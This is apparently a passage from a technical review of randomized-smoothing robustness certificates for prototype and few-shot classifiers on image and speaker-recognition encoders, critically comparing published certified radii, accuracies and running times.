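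The figures in the last row are not valid guarantees for the system as deployed. In that row, the program adjusts the class vectors again for every query, using 100 noisy copies of the query and no label. The adjustment favors confident and consistent predictions, so the votes become nearly unanimous and certified accuracy stays close to clean accuracy. But the smoothing theorem requires the same base classifier at x and at x + δ. An attacked image would produce different class vectors and hence a different classifier, which the certificate does not cover. The row above does not have this problem, because its class vectors are fixed before any query arrives.

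Denoisers also did badly on images unlike those they were trained on. On chest X-rays with two possible labels, the version with a diffusion denoiser had a clean accuracy of 44% to 56%, no better than guessing. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 6.0%, compared with 47.6% for descriptions tuned on noisy images.

### Trained prototypes on familiar classes

Xia and colleagues probably report the strongest published results for a prototype classifier on a pretrained encoder, but not on a few-shot task. With CLIP and both added modules, clean accuracy on the 50 ImageNet classes was 95.9%. Smoothing at σ = 0.5 reduced accuracy to 86.7% at radius zero, and half of the images had a certified radius of at least 1.0. With SigLIP 2 instead of CLIP, clean accuracy was 97.7%, smoothed accuracy at radius zero was 91.3%, and 64.0% of the images had a certified radius of at least 1.0.

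These results depend on a trained layer between the encoder and the prototypes. Xia and colleagues also measured the stability of CLIP's own embeddings, as the radius within which the smoothed embedding keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the clean one. Under their theorem, a label's certified radius can exceed this radius by at most 0.67σ, or 0.34 here. Only 9.2% of images kept the similarity at or above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.625, so with plain CLIP embeddings at most 9.2% could have had a label certified at a radius of 1.0, compared with the 50.0% reported with the trained layer. The layer apparently pulls together noisy images of each class it was trained on, which a few-shot classifier cannot do for new classes.

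The certified radii would be smaller for a one-shot task with prototypes at right angles. If an image of average stability has an embedding exactly at its own prototype, and noise only shortens that embedding, the cosine method certifies a radius of about 0.27, and projection onto the axis between the prototypes certifies about 0.45. Most queries would have smaller certified radii than these.

Xia and colleagues ran label voting on the same encoders and found that it performed about as well as their own method. With CLIP, label voting certified 73.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 53.0% at radius 1.0, while their method certified 72.6% and 50.0%. The comparison favours their method, because they computed the voting radii from a lower confidence bound but their own radii from the estimated score. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality would lower the score by 0.019. For prototypes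 at right angles, no radius could then exceed about 0.51. A bound that adapts to the variance would lower the score by less.

The attacks don't show how conservative the certificates are. With CLIP, accuracy under the stronger attack stayed between 86.2% and 87.0% at almost every norm limit from 0.5 to 16. The attack gained nothing from a limit 32 times as large, so it was probably ineffective at finding misclassified inputs. It tried to turn the embedding away from its original direction, which it could do without moving the embedding into another class.

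### Speaker recognition

Korzh and colleagues used far less noise, σ = 0.01 on the waveform. Their two encoders identified 95.0% and 88.3% of speakers correctly before smoothing. They don't give these figures after smoothing, but they do report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects claimed identities at the same rate. Smoothing raised it from 0.34% to 0.89% for the better encoder and from 1.17% to 1.40% for the other.

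The radii are correspondingly small, with the certified curves reaching about 0.004 at the default noise level. A three-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 48,000 values, so a change of that norm, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.6 of a step in a 16-bit audio file. The classifiers withstood much larger changes in the attacks Korzh and colleagues tried, though the researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks exist.

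As with images, more noise gave larger radii and lower accuracy. More enrolled speakers made the task harder. Extra recordings per speaker helped at first, but beyond some number they made almost no difference, so a larger support set can't fully compensate for noise in the query. Longer recordings improved certified accuracy, probably because they give the encoder more signal to average, as larger images do.

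### Which radii can be compared

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* shows that comparing certificates can be misleading when the noise was added in different spaces. On recordings of environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, adding noise to a table of frequency intensities certified 68.42% of clips with a nonzero radius, while adding it to the waveform certified 65.53%. The higher figure doesn't show that the classifier is more robust, because that certificate covers changes to the computed intensities without identifying which changes to the sound could cause them. On spoken keywords, adding noise to the waveform gave the higher figure, 92.10% compared with 91.59%.

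Equal radii can mean different things even in the same kind of space. At σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 for both the keywords and the environmental sounds. The medians match because of the sample size, since 10,000 unanimous votes can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ. The radius was 84 decibels below the norm of the recording for keywords and 91 decibels below it for environmental sounds. These figures differ because the environmental clips last five seconds instead of one at the same average power, which makes their norm √5 times as large.

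Image size has the same effect. A 224×224 image has 2.67 times the norm of an 84×84 image with similar brightness, so a radius of 0.5 on the smaller image is proportionally as large as 1.33 on the larger one. A fair comparison between Pautov and colleagues' small images and CLIP's larger ones must allow for this difference.

Clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 reduced the share of certified keywords from 92.25% to 80.05%. The certificate remains valid for the system that includes clipping, but that system is a different classifier. The recordings were loud enough to exceed the range even without the noise, so clipping changed the waveform about 270 times as much as the noise did. Most of the lost accuracy therefore probably comes from distorting the recorded sound.

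*Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) also illustrates how the average certified radius can mislead, using bird images and classifiers that predict human-readable concepts. It randomly flips concepts and certifies how many flips a prediction can withstand. More flipping could lower accuracy while increasing the average certified radius. Part of that increase may be a selection effect, since the average covers only correctly classified inputs on which the program did not abstain. If difficult inputs drop out, the average can rise even if no individual radius increases. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius avoids this problem because misclassified inputs and abstentions stay in the denominator.

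### Time

A certificate against poisoned support examples takes almost no extra computation unless it uses noise, in which case the encoder has to process every image many times. Lai and colleagues report the following times in seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, in a table labelled as covering ten tasks.

| Method | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCert | 1.9 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
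| LeFCert | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| LeFCert-L | 18.7 | 51.3 | 20.1 |
| LeFCert-LD | 42.5 | 3,678 | 3,717 |

On tieredImageNet, smoothing multiplied the running time by about 9, and the denoiser multiplied it by another 72, to just over an hour. That hour may cover one task rather than ten, which would make the real time ten times longer. Lai and colleagues describe the times for the smoothed versions as per task in their text, and the number of images to denoise supports this reading. Each task has 50 support images and 5 queries, so 1,000 copies of each make 55,000 images per task, or 550,000 for ten tasks. Denoising all 550,000 in 3,678 seconds would require a rate of about 150 images per second. Hussein and colleagues' figures for a diffusion denoiser work out to only about 36 per second on an A100, a faster card.

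Most of this computation goes into the support images. If thousands of queries share a support set, the computation per query approaches that needed for the query's own 1,000 copies. With the denoiser, that still takes more than a minute per query at the slower rate implied by the text, about 15 copies per second.

Hussein and colleagues needed 4 minutes and 40 seconds to certify one image with the diffusion denoiser and 10,000 copies. A specially trained denoiser took 17 seconds per image, after almost nine hours of training. Their own method took 40 seconds to tune and 1.9 seconds to certify. For speaker recognition, Korzh and colleagues report about 30 seconds with one encoder and 120 with the other.

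Using fewer copies saves time but shortens the radius. A unanimous vote certifies a radius of 3.20σ with 10,000 copies, 2.46σ with 1,000 and 1.50σ with 100. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that searches for the smallest number of copies that keeps the loss of radius below a set limit. For many applications, cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 1,000 seems worth losing about a quarter of the radius.

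Averaging a few copies can also make a system harder to attack, but it doesn't certify anything. Xia and colleagues found that using 8 copies increased the time to caption an image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds, and using 64 increased it to 4.04 seconds. At the same rate, the 10,000 copies they used for their certificates would take about nine minutes per image.

An encoder with a known Lipschitz constant does not need these repeated passes. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses such an encoder. This adds computation during training instead, and the Lipschitz constraint can reduce accuracy.
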